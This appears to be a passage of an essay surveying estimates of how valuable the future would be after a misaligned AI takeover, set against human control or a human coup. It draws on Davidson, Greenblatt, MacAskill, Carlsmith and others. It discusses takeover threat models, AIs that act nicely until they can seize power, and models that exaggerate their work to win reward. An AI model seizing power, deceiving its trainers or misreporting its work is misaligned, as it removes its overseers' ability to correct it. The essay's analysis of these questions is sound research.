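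An unaligned AI holds a random selection of the million sets of values. If it holds 50, there is a 50 in 1,000,000 chance that Shah's values are among them, in which case they get 1/50 of the AI's effort. Shah's expected share is therefore 1/1,000,000, and it is the same however many sets the AI holds. That makes the unaligned future worth a thousandth as much to Shah as the aligned one. Shah meant the calculation to show only that, all else being equal, replacing the values in charge with a random selection is bad for anyone who already has some influence.

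Barnett replied that utilitarianism isn't an extremely unlikely value for other civilizations to hold. He compared it to pyramids, simple structures that many civilizations would come up with. Humans aren't obsessed with building them, which suggests that an alien or AI civilization could easily be as interested in pyramids as we are, or more so. Likewise, he argued, "create lots of good experiences" is a simple aim, and humans' modest interest in it doesn't suggest that we are unusually devoted to it.

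In the model, the fraction depends on how much weight an average AI gives to utilitarian goals compared with the weight humans give them. If humans give them 1 percent, the unaligned future is as good as the aligned one when an average AI also gives them 1 percent, a tenth as good when it gives them 0.1 percent, and three times as good when it gives them 3 percent.

Shah thought the average AI would give them less. In Shah's view, humans become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, not just because the idea is simple, and an AI might lack feelings, empathy or both. Barnett answered that AIs will probably have feelings, and will at least be able to model other minds well. He added that explicit utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, more common among autistic people, who often have less of the empathy that involves sharing others' emotions. Shah thought this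 pattern is weak evidence about minds that might have no such empathy, because nearly all humans have some.

Barnett also asked whether Shah would worry as much about the next generation of humans. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a doctrine 500 years ago, so human values also drift a great deal. Shah agreed that it would be bad if our descendants saw glory only in war and had the power to act on that view across the universe. But he expected future people to have much more in common with him than unaligned AIs would, and he thought people would soon be able to set values more deliberately.

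### Which unaligned AIs?

The disagreement narrowed when Barnett explained that the AIs he called "unaligned" would still be trained to behave well. Even if every alignment researcher quit, he said, engineers would keep using human feedback to make their products helpful and kind, because customers want that. He compared such AIs to employees, who need wages because they don't share all of their employer's preferences, but who still fit in and do what the company needs.

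Shah said he might well agree with Barnett about AIs like those, but would call that situation "pretty successful with alignment." Christiano's readers had made nearly the same objection about the simulated civilization. In both cases the successor does well because a test for niceness or years of commercial training has already removed the worst candidates. Greenblatt's fraction is for AIs that got past such a process and seized power, so a high value for Barnett's employees wouldn't refute it.

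Barnett thought there was more than a 30 percent chance, and maybe more than 40 percent, that alignment work does net harm by total utilitarian standards. Shah agreed that alignment work was plausibly harmful by those standards, but objected to using such an uncertain claim to make readers skeptical of slowing AI down.

If an unaligned future is at least as good as the aligned one in 30 percent of cases, as estimated, and never worse than nothing in the rest, it keeps at least 30 percent of the value on average. That is twice the 15 percent Barnett gave in 2023 for unaligned AI built tomorrow, a figure that also counted losses to people already alive.

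## Rankings of AI takeover against human takeover

Greenblatt and Barnett compared AIs with humans in general. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, compares them with a much worse group, the people who might use AI to seize the world for themselves. His *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), posted on LessWrong in January as rough notes, argued that a takeover by one person or a small group could plausibly be the worse outcome. Forethought later published a cleaned-up version, in which he was "honestly leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover."

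Davidson compares AI takeover with human takeover, a much lower benchmark than the ordinary human control used in Greenblatt's estimate of 10 to 30 percent, so the two views are compatible. Someone who values an AI takeover at 20 percent of ordinary human control will agree with Davidson if they value a dictator's future at only 15 percent.

### The human takeover he has in mind

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson described three ways for a tiny group to seize a country with AI's help. The group could subvert the existing military, perhaps through a hidden back door in its software. It could build its own armed forces and economy. Or it could win office and then remove the checks on its power, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela. Past dictators needed many people to collect taxes and carry guns, and those people could refuse. AIs that obey one person would remove that limit.

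The AIs in these scenarios are aligned, because they do what their owner wants. In the 2025 podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, AXRP host Daniel Filan remarked that the technology behind a president's loyal robot army "is just alignment." Better alignment could therefore turn some AI takeovers into human ones, which is a reason to worry if human takeovers are worse.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* does not count cases in which a human group controls the AIs as AI takeover. In practice, AI takeover and human takeover may be hard to separate. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that a coup leader would have to trust the AIs, because most of the humans who could supervise them would oppose the coup. Misaligned AIs could then easily keep power for themselves. If the AIs handed power to the leader, alignment had probably been going well.

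### Why AIs might behave better than people

Davidson first compares ordinary people with ordinary AIs, before any takeover. He thinks people fall far short of their own moral standards, and that today's models are more patient, honest and selfless. He attributes the difference to what each was rewarded for. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life still rewards subtler forms of it. AI models also learn about selfishness from human text, but developers then train them on human ratings, which favor kind and helpful answers. Developers can watch what a model does in training and read much of its reasoning, whereas evolution "wasn't even trying to reward only good behaviour."

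In January Davidson wrote that AIs only ever get rewards for *being* nice. He later changed this to *appearing* nice, which is more accurate but weakens the argument. One reader had objected that a smart enough AI would act as nicely as possible until it had a chance to take over, whatever its goals were, so its behavior in training can't show whether those goals are good. Davidson accepts that developers may increasingly reward very capable AIs for tricking them. He hopes they can avoid this by starting with AIs that people can still check and working up from there.

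The evidence about current AI behavior is thin. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* collected studies of language models playing economic games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people. In a different game, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate over many generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to help each other.

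The reader guessed that Claude was more altruistic than the median Westerner and that most other models were about as altruistic or slightly less so. But the models had no money at stake and no use for money, and all of them are now old.

Current models' good behavior may also be weak evidence of how more capable AIs would behave. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly, so the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers hasn't really arrived yet.

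### How a takeover changes the estimate

The relevant comparison is between the AIs and the people who would actually seize power, a condition that also lowers Greenblatt's figure. Davidson points out that we know a fair amount about human values, such as that most people like happiness, games, love and friendship. Nobody knows what future AIs will value, so we should consider a much wider range of possibilities for them. He thinks that learning of a takeover could therefore lower our opinion of the AIs' values much more than it would lower our opinion of the humans' values.

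This table shows one made-up set of opinions about what a random person and a future AI would do with the world. A score of 100 means a future as good as one under ordinary human control, and 0 means a worthless one.

| Score | Chance for a random person | Chance for a future AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 25 | 20% | 10% |
| 50 | 60% | 10% |
| 75 | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 0% | 40% |

The AI's average score is 62.5 and the person's is 50. If only those who score 25 or less would seize power, the person's average falls to 25 and the AI's falls to about 8, because zeros make up two thirds of the AI's remaining scores: (20 × 0 + 10 × 25) ÷ 30 ≈ 8.

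Davidson drew a graph to illustrate this point, then corrected it. He thinks that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law, property and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on their long-term goals. An agent with excellent goals but no such scruples would still want power, because it would help the agent achieve those goals.

An AI takeover would therefore mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept human correction and control. It would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good goals. Davidson adds that corrigibility may be harder to instill than good goals. Some people at MIRI, for example, think corrigibility is unnatural for a capable mind.

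To see how the correction changes the numbers, suppose a milder rule in which anyone can seize power, but people who score 50 or less are twice as likely to do so as people who score higher.

| | Average before | If only scores of 25 or less seize power | If scores of 50 or less are twice as likely to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random person | 50 | 25 | 47 |
| Future AI | 62.5 | 8 | 50 |

Human takeover is much better than AI takeover under the strict rule and almost equal to it under the milder one. AI takeover comes out well ahead, 50 to 25, only if the milder rule is applied to AIs and the strict one to people. Davidson's ranking is therefore justified only if there is reason to think that seizing power reveals more about a person's character than about an AI's goals.

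### The kind of person who seizes power

People vary enormously in how moral they are, and he expects those who seize the world for themselves would tend to be self-obsessed, with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy), and might also be sadistic or vengeful. An AI with strange goals would have no reason to want anyone to suffer, which is also why Soares gave Strong Dystopia almost no probability.

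Cruelty could matter more than the average score suggests, because a future can be worse than nothing. If a human takeover scores 25 on the scale above in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth the ruler causes enough suffering to score −200, the average is 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 200 = 2.5, well below the AI's 8 under the strict rule.

Davidson also gives a reason for hope about human rulers. Many bad people behave badly because they gain from it, and a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from mistreating others. Rose Hadshar's 80,000 Hours guide, *Extreme power concentration*, similarly argues that a government nobody can overthrow has no practical need to torture dissidents, though it might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. Hadshar adds that someone decent might take power reluctantly to stop a reckless race to build AI, but she doesn't find these hopes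 particularly compelling.

Davidson expects an AI that takes over to be extremely competent, so he thinks it would avoid disastrous mistakes such as mishandling threats. He calls this "a very big deal." It seems less important than that because, as he says, a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. Someone who had just used AI to conquer the world would have plenty of advice, though they might ignore it.

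### Whether good goals could survive

Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?*, a set of rough notes by Mia Taylor, suggests how an AI that turned against its developers might still keep some of the good values they tried to teach it. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants its AI to behave. A model might learn simple values early in training, before it is clever enough to fake good behavior, and keep them. Or it might learn most of the intended values but make exceptions where breaking them earned rewards. Honesty would be at particular risk, since a model can often score better by exaggerating the quality of its work.

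Taylor also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that developers who failed at one part of alignment were probably wrong about something important in how AIs acquire values. They should therefore be less confident that the other parts worked. This counts against Davidson's correction but doesn't cancel it.

Some traits that would be good in an AI ruler also make a takeover more likely. For example, an AI that cares about the distant future and very large numbers of beings has more to gain from seizing power. Taylor thinks good habits of moral reflection have less of this drawback, so developers could try to teach those early. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) give the chance of improving futures in which AI takes over as one reason to work on what character AIs should have.

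### Davidson's doubt about automated tasks

Davidson worries that he has relied too much on the AIs of early 2025. Developers were running out of internet text, and he expected them to train future AIs largely on tasks such as programming and games, with software checking the results. That training would reward whatever made an AI productive. The AI might end up with a strong desire to solve hard problems, a dislike of wasting resources, or an aversion to seeing on the clock that a task is running late.

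If an AI with drives like these took over, it might use the future in ways that have almost no value to humans. But Davidson expects AIs to get some training in kindness and honesty, so he thinks they could create a lot of value even if they wasted large parts of the future. He expects the amount of training to depend on the job, with AIs that work as counselors or teachers probably getting a lot and AIs that do engineering or logistics perhaps only a little.

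He suggests that developers could train a programming AI inside a simulated company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes be rated on how well it treated them. He thinks this would make a takeover less likely and, if one happened anyway, make a better future more likely.

### Whether alignment is easy or hard

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that Davidson was right only if alignment is easy. Hubinger thought it would probably be easy enough for the ranking to hold if developers had kept to learning from text plus a little training on human ratings. But he expected them to rely much more on rewarding results, as OpenAI had with its o1 model, which he thought would probably make alignment much harder.

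Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment affected only the chance of a takeover, since his post was about how bad one would be. Hubinger said it affected both, because it also determines how bad the AI's values are likely to be.

The reader who thought training can't distinguish good goals from bad took this further. If alignment is hard, nearly every capable AI has more or less random goals, so a takeover reveals nothing new about them. In the example above, this reader would score a future AI close to 0 from the start, and neither rule would change that score much.

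Davidson expects AIs to want things that people can recognize and broadly approve of, rather than random things, because the world divides naturally into concepts that humans and AIs both pick up. One critic objected that AIs often learn goals their trainers never intended. For example, an AI meant to spot tumors in pictures may learn to spot the rulers that appear beside them. Another reader replied that this shows AIs may not want what we tell them to want, but that people can easily understand the goal of finding rulers. The critic agreed and said that the expectation of stranger goals in more complex systems was only intuition.

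### Readers who prefer a human takeover

A reader who had spent time at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies risks of extreme suffering, said people there had often discussed whether AI or human takeover would be worse. The reader recalled that several LessWrong users had also considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The reader found that Davidson's own arguments supported the same conclusion, though with significant uncertainty, and noticed that others were treating the "might" in his title as "will."

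In other replies, one critic argued that almost no competent human wants everyone dead, while many unaligned goals would lead to extinction as a side effect. Another reader answered that no human has ever had enough power to test the claim about humans. This reader noted that Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and argued that a Hitler who could replace anyone with AIs might kill more than 95 percent of humanity. The critic thought most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, such as being loved or feared by them, and guessed that AI imitations wouldn't satisfy a dictator. The other reader expected AIs to make better company than humans.

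The critic thought it mattered enormously that some people survived, even if a dictator killed most of them, because the regime could still change. Another commenter gave this possibility of change as the main reason to prefer a human takeover, arguing that a human ruler is easier to kill than a superintelligence, can change their mind under outside influence, and is more likely to value other people for their own sake. When someone objected that the ruler would ask AI how to make their power permanent, the commenter agreed, but still thought a human regime would be easier to escape.

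A chance of recovery can greatly raise the expected value of a human takeover. If the takeover scores 25 but has a one in three chance of giving way to ordinary human control, which scores 100, its expected value is 2/3 × 25 + 1/3 × 100 = 50, equal to the AI's score under the milder rule. One in three may be too high. Hadshar points out that strikes and uprisings lose their force once AIs do the work and the fighting, and that an AI government could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator died.

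### Rankings and ratios since then

On AXRP in August 2025, Davidson said that AI-enabled coups were perhaps second in importance to AI takeover, but he thought extra effort on coups was worth more because far fewer people were working on them. This is consistent with his January ranking, since a less bad outcome can be the more important risk if it is more likely. Hadshar is more cautious, saying that many scenarios would involve both humans and AIs gaining power and that it is "not immediately obvious that one is much worse than the other."

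None of them gives a ratio as an estimate. The LessWrong commenter who doubted that a coup leader could control the AIs mentioned one only as a hypothetical, warning that people who think a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover need to be careful about side effects when they try to prevent coups. For those people, a measure that made human takeover five percentage points less likely would do net harm if it made AI takeover more than half a point more likely. For someone who shares Davidson's lean, the same measure would be worthwhile unless it made AI takeover more than five points more likely.

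## Models that put a number on the long-term future

Davidson could rank human and AI takeovers without estimating how good the future would be if nobody seized power. Other work at Forethought does put numbers on that future. Nearly all of this work treats the future after a misaligned AI takeover as worth roughly zero, mostly by definition rather than by argument.

### Surviving and flourishing

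In the *Better Futures* series of August 2025, MacAskill splits the value of the future into two numbers. "Surviving" is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Flourishing" is how good he expects the future to be if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the best feasible future. His own rough estimates are more than 80 percent for Surviving and less than 10 percent for Flourishing.

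Multiplying 80 percent by 10 percent gives an expected value of 8 percent of the best feasible future. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise this by 2 points, to 10 percent. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it by 72 points, to 80 percent. MacAskill concludes that making good futures better is roughly comparable in priority to preventing catastrophes, even though it is probably harder.

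His argument becomes slightly stronger if AI takeovers have some value, so he has little reason to defend valuing them at zero. Suppose every failure to survive is an AI takeover, and the resulting future is worth 20 percent as much as one under human control, or 2 percent of the best feasible future. Preventing all takeovers, which have a probability of 0.2, would then gain 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6 points instead of 2.

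### What "roughly zero" means

MacAskill and Trammell (2025) set out the two-number model more carefully in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, a supplement to the series. They count humanity as failing to survive if something locks in a near-zero future, meaning one within 0.1 percentage points of zero on a scale where the best feasible future is 100 percent. They rejected a stricter definition, which counts only futures worth exactly nothing, because from many perspectives a future after a misaligned takeover is "very unlikely to have literally 0 value."

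That band is very narrow. If human control achieves 10 percent of the best feasible value, a takeover falls inside the band only if it is worth no more than 1 percent as much as human control. Soares's odds can imply a fraction that small. Greenblatt's estimate of 10 to 30 percent would put a takeover at 1 to 3 percent of the best feasible value, so by this definition humanity would count as having "survived".

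MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge in a footnote that their division counts some AI takeovers and human coups as failures to survive, and others as surviving into a poor future. They find this unintuitive but couldn't think of a better division, and theirs does put the classic takeover stories, in which essentially all value is gone, among the failures. They also considered separating futures that humans control from those they don't, but thought the line was very blurry and that the expected value of the future after a loss of human control is *not* about zero. They think some people should be working to raise it. The series therefore treats the worst takeovers as worthless by definition, but not the average loss of human control, for which it gives no figure.

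The existence of aliens could also make the value of an AI future negative. Suppose that, if no civilization came from Earth, aliens would use half of the resources we would have used, and would use them as well as we are likely to. MacAskill and Trammell assume that two civilizations that met would split the contested resources evenly. An AI from Earth that produced nothing of value would then keep aliens from using a quarter of the resources we would have used. If the expected human future is worth 10, the AI future is worth −2.5, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth about 100. This is far outside the near-zero band, and the takeover would again count as survival, even though the resulting future would be worse than nothing.

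To avoid this, they suggest setting zero at the value of a takeover by AIs that spread through space, have no feelings and pursue something like paperclips. Greenblatt used nearly the same zero point in his podcast. This choice makes the model tidier, but it makes the worst kind of takeover worth zero by definition.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* comes closest in the series to discussing the question directly. In it, MacAskill points out that anyone who calls AI takeover bad for the long term must judge that an AI civilization would be worse than a human-controlled one, not only that some civilization is better than none. He suspects most readers do judge this, but he sees no strong reason for someone to be confident in that judgment yet refuse to say whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

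Someone could refuse to make any of these judgments and treat all civilizations as equally good in expectation. An AI takeover would then keep 100 percent of the value of human control. Preventing human extinction would also matter about 75 percent less than it seems to, because MacAskill gives roughly even odds that another species would replace us, and roughly even odds that aliens would if none did. That leaves a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent chance that nobody uses the space.

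### Whether futures come in two clusters

Rounding takeovers down to zero would be more reasonable if nearly all futures were either almost worthless or close to the best. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, calls this Dichotomy and argues against it. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time. If so, a civilization good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value might end up achieving 90 percent. Bensinger's comparison with a combination lock supports a similar view for a different reason.

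The paper's main example against Dichotomy is an immortal dictator, who could learn what is morally valuable and not care, or could avoid learning it, and the future could end up almost anywhere between the worst and the best. Different groups might also divide up the resources of space, and some would use their share better than others. The paper adds that Dichotomy doesn't hold up well for someone who is unsure which moral view is right.

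The paper still counts a near-worthless future created by a misaligned AI as an existential catastrophe, even if the AI keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. But its arguments against Dichotomy apply to AI rulers too, since an AI that controlled everything could also want things that are partly good. Without Dichotomy, there is no general reason to assume that a takeover is worth 0 instead of 5 or 25 percent.

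### Why human control may also fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect so little from human control because they think many separate things must go right. They describe several ways for a rich, free and peaceful society to lose most of its potential value without noticing:

- People might own huge numbers of digital minds and treat them as software. Or they might give those minds full voting rights and so lose control of society to them, which is a disaster on views that give special importance to human values.
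- Whoever reaches other star systems first might claim them, leaving nearly everything to a few people.
- Governments might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most now ban recreational drugs.
- The first generation able to fix its values permanently might do so before thinking them through.

They compare this with a person who has good health, friends and money but severe depression. This person is one problem away from one of the best lives anyone has today, but may be about as well off as the median person.

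In one illustrative model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to score anything between 0 and 1. Each factor scores 0.5 on average, so with five factors the average future scores 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. A future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034, while one better than 99.9 percent of them scores about 0.48. The average future is therefore about 6.5 percent as valuable as this very lucky one, and about 5 percent as valuable as the best feasible future, which scores about 0.64 in the model.

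This model multiplies its five factors, so small differences between humans and AIs compound quickly. An AI that did three quarters as well as humans on each factor would create about 24 percent as much value (0.75⁵). An AI that matched humans on four factors and ignored the fifth would create none.

The factors probably aren't independent, though. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also make better decisions about space. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, the average future scores about 17 percent instead of 3 percent.

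If societies tend to do well or badly at everything, preventing a takeover is worth less than it first appears. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19 percent of the best feasible value if it avoided one. A badly run world has a 38 percent risk and would achieve 1 percent. Averaged over the two worlds, the future after survival is worth 10 percent. But someone who learns that they have prevented a catastrophe should be 95 percent sure that they live in the badly run world (0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02) = 0.95). The future they saved is then worth 1.9 percent on average (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19).

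MacAskill and Trammell also give an opposing argument. Computers might be able to do far more with each operation than anyone now knows how to achieve. AI would then improve faster and be more dangerous, but a good future could also contain more value, so the worlds where AI is most dangerous might also be the most valuable to save. They find this less convincing than the first argument but call the matter debatable.

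### Four things that have to go right

The most detailed calculation is in the appendix to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026 also titled *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* The note examines whether people who want to improve the future should plan for advanced AI arriving soon or later. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future without one would be better, so the appendix estimates how valuable that future would be if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

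Two people made the estimates, Mia and Will, presumably Mia Taylor and William MacAskill of Forethought. Each multiplied four probabilities:

- **Power stays spread out.** Fewer than 20 people controlling almost all of the world's resources would count as a failure.
- **No other catastrophe happens,** such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers that kills everyone or makes the far future much worse.
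- **Enough people have good-enough values,** meaning values that would become near-best ones if those people reflected well.
- **Reflection and compromise work.** People don't fix their values too early, suppress important truths or fall for ideas that corrupt them, and groups with different values can strike deals that give each much of what it wants.

Each probability assumes that no AI takeover happens and that everything earlier in the list goes right.

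| | Mia 2027 | Mia 2035 | Mia 2045 | Will 2027 | Will 2035 | Will 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power stays spread out | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Reflection and compromise work | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| *Value of the future* | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

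Mia's figure for 2027, for example, is 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21. Her four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note. With that correction, she values the 2035 future about 75 percent more than the 2045 one, instead of 93 percent.

The power estimates depend mostly on which country gets far enough ahead to dominate all its rivals. For 2027, Mia gives the United States an 85 percent chance of dominance and China 10 percent. She thinks a tiny group would then seize power in 22 percent of the American cases and about 50 percent of the Chinese ones, for a total risk of 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24 percent. By 2045 she expects the risk of an American coup to be much lower, because AI would probably improve more slowly and institutions would be better prepared. But she gives China a 50 percent chance of dominance by then, which by itself adds about 25 percentage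 points of risk.

A reader objected that the note hardly explains why the United States would lose its lead. It does give some reasons, for example that China could learn to make its own advanced chips and might expand industrial production faster, but Mia and Will don't show how they got their percentages from these reasons.

Mia's totals are three to five times Will's, mainly because of the third factor. Will gives some weight to the possibility that only people already somewhat sympathetic to utilitarianism have good-enough values, and few powerful people may qualify. Will also thinks that a group of more than 20 people sharing control could still be very small, which makes it less likely that any of them has the right values. Mia calls several of her figures "illegible guesses," and Will is especially unsure about reflection.

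Mia and Will both value the 2035 future most. Mia's estimate for 2035 is 29 percent higher than for 2027, and Will's is 54 percent higher. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone should therefore focus on preventing a takeover in a 2027 world only if they could cut the risk there by at least 29 percent more than in a 2035 world on Mia's estimates, or 54 percent more on Will's. The note says that experienced researchers who can start now plausibly meet this condition, but that it is less clear whether funders do. It also says that Mia and Will might have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on another day.

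### What the four factors leave out

Mia and Will measure value on a scale where the future after an AI takeover is 0 and the best achievable future is 1. For simplicity, they also assume that nobody can change the value of the future after a takeover. Their totals therefore don't estimate how good that future would be, and help only with the benchmark in the retained fraction.

The totals aren't quite estimates of the benchmark either. The calculation treats the expected value of the future as the chance of reaching a near-best future, which the *Better Futures* series defines as one worth at least 90 percent of the best feasible future. It gives no value to a future that fails on any of the four factors and assumes that a future that succeeds on all four is certain to be near-best. Mia and Will set that last probability to 1 because they had no strong opinion on how it changes with the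 date. The note says that its simplifying assumptions are too strong.

Setting the last probability to 1 makes the totals too high, but doesn't affect the comparison between dates if the true probability is the same for all of them. Counting every failed future as worth zero makes the totals too low, and matters much more for Will than for Mia. If failed futures are worth 5 percent of the best on average, Mia's total for 2027 rises from 0.21 to about 0.25, while Will's more than doubles, from 0.044 to about 0.09. The advantage of 2035 over 2027 in Will's estimates also shrinks, from 54 percent to about 25 percent.

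Some failures could instead have negative value. Will's figures imply a 20 percent chance that a tiny group controls everything in the 2027 case. If those futures had an average value of −0.22, they would cancel Will's total of 0.044 (0.20 × 0.22). A small amount of deliberate cruelty could be enough, as with Greenblatt's estimate for AI control.

MacAskill and Trammell likewise assume that the expected value of the future after survival is positive, although they allow that it could be negative in the worlds most in need of saving, where threats and extreme suffering are probably more likely. MacAskill classes the risk of astronomical suffering under Flourishing. In draft work he gives bad things such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness, but he expects people to miss opportunities for good much more often than they create bad. He therefore suspects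 that making good futures better is generally the higher priority, though he is far from certain.

### Earlier longtermist models

By 2018, longtermists were debating whether the future's value is positive or negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) asked in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* whether it is good to prevent human extinction, given that the survivors might fill space with suffering.

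Brauner and Grosse-Holz started by imagining that humans, farmed animals and wild animals spread to other planets much as they live today. Their model gave a positive total if they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, because happy humans dominated the sum. The total became negative if they used the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals then dominated. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth of a human by the first method and a hundredth by the second. Such animals vastly outnumber people, so the choice of method can reverse the result. Brauner and Grosse-Holz added that other low-confidence assumptions could reverse it again.

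Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more trust in a general argument about preferences. Future people will probably care about some things we value and some things we are indifferent to, but they are very unlikely to value exactly what we find bad. If they have the power to get what they want, the total value of the future should be positive on many moral views. Like Soares's similar reasoning about the worst outcomes, this argument covers deliberate choices better than side effects, such as the suffering caused by factory farmers who want meat, not suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that most of the expected harm in the future plausibly comes from indifferent or malicious rulers.

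They also considered who might settle space if humans died out, including an AI that humans had created and failed to control. They thought such alternatives might be worse on average than settlement by humans or their descendants, and gave this as one reason to prevent extinction. Their summary ranks these futures but doesn't estimate what fraction of a human future's value a misaligned AI would achieve. In a rough calculation about whether our descendants might rescue suffering aliens, they assumed that people will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on the opposite.

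Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, who also doubted that preventing extinction is good on balance, recommended Anthony DiGiovanni's 2021 critique of the article. DiGiovanni thought the ratio should be at most 10 to 1, partly because the agents who spread furthest will tend to favor creating more life, even when this increases suffering. If the ratio is 10 instead of 40 and nothing else changes, human settlement of space creates more suffering than it relieves.

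DiGiovanni also objected to weighing happiness and suffering equally. If enough small pleasures can make up for any amount of agony, then a world where everyone flourishes is worse than one with a huge number of people who only suffer, as long as the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. DiGiovanni found this much harder to accept than the idea that some suffering is too extreme for any happiness to outweigh.

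Another of DiGiovanni's arguments applies even to people who don't give suffering special weight, and it is a problem for models that score every imperfect future as zero. Many longtermists think a good future needs many separate things to go right, but intense pain is bad by itself. A future that misses some of those requirements could lack nearly everything good but still contain plenty that is bad, which would make its value negative. Moorhouse and MacAskill's product of factors leaves out this possibility because it can never fall below zero.

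DiGiovanni gave a test for people who think human settlement of space would do net harm. On that view, preventing human extinction is still good if x is greater than 1 ÷ p, where p is the chance that someone else settles space after humans die out and x is how many times worse that would be than human settlement. With MacAskill's 50 percent chance that aliens arrive, preventing extinction would be good only if alien settlement were more than twice as bad as human settlement.

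If that someone else is an unaligned AI, p may be close to 1, so the AI needs to be only slightly worse than humans for the test to favor human survival. DiGiovanni thought, very tentatively, that such an AI would cause slightly *less* suffering than humans would. On that view, both futures have negative value, but the AI future is less bad. The retained fraction is then misleading. If human control is worth −10 and the AI future −9, the AI future "keeps" 90 percent of the value of human control, even though it is the better of the two.

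## Surveys and elicited probabilities

In its models, Forethought mostly assumes that a future after a misaligned takeover is worth about zero. The closest thing to a poll on that assumption began with *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith broke the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

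Carlsmith put 65 percent on people being able to build highly capable AIs that plan and understand how power works, and 80 percent on strong incentives to build them. He put 40 percent on safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using. He gave 65 percent to some of these AIs seeking power and doing more than a trillion dollars of damage, and 40 percent to this ending with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered. He gave 95 percent to the sixth premise, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The six numbers multiply to about 5 percent, though by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

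### Carlsmith's reasons for 95 percent

Carlsmith wrote that he hadn't thought very much about the sixth premise. He borrowed a loose definition from Ord, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilization could realistically take.

One reason to doubt the premise is that all sufficiently intelligent minds might end up with similar goals, perhaps because those goals are objectively right. Carlsmith rejects the appeal to objective rightness. He argues that an AI programmed to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win, or to fight poverty, just because it became smarter and learned what people mean by "good." He finds it harder to judge whether intelligent agents might converge on cooperation because it benefits them. But that incentive depends on how powerful the other side is, so he thinks it unwise to rely on it when AIs are much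 more powerful than humans.

Carlsmith also mentions that the AIs might be conscious, feel pleasure, get what they want or be partly aligned, but he doesn't examine these possibilities. Barnett's later case for unaligned AI rests largely on them, so Carlsmith's 95 percent reflects a judgment about Barnett's arguments but does little to answer them.

The premise covers only disempowerment that humans didn't intend. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AIs, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may turn out to be right, but that people should choose it knowingly.

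### What the reviewers said

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft. Carlsmith (2021) published most of their reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and later added two more. The twelve public reviewers answered as follows on the sixth premise.

| Probability that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| 98% | Three people, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda |
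| 95% | Eli Lifland |
| 90% | Ben Levinstein |
| 80% | Christian Tarsney |
| 75% | Ben Garfinkel |
| 70% | An anonymous software engineer on an AI research team |
| 50% | Leopold Aschenbrenner |
| Far below 0.1% | An anonymous academic computer scientist |
| No separate figure | Nate Soares, David Wallace |

The computer scientist may have misread the premise. Without that answer, the figures run from 50 to 98 percent, with a median of 90.

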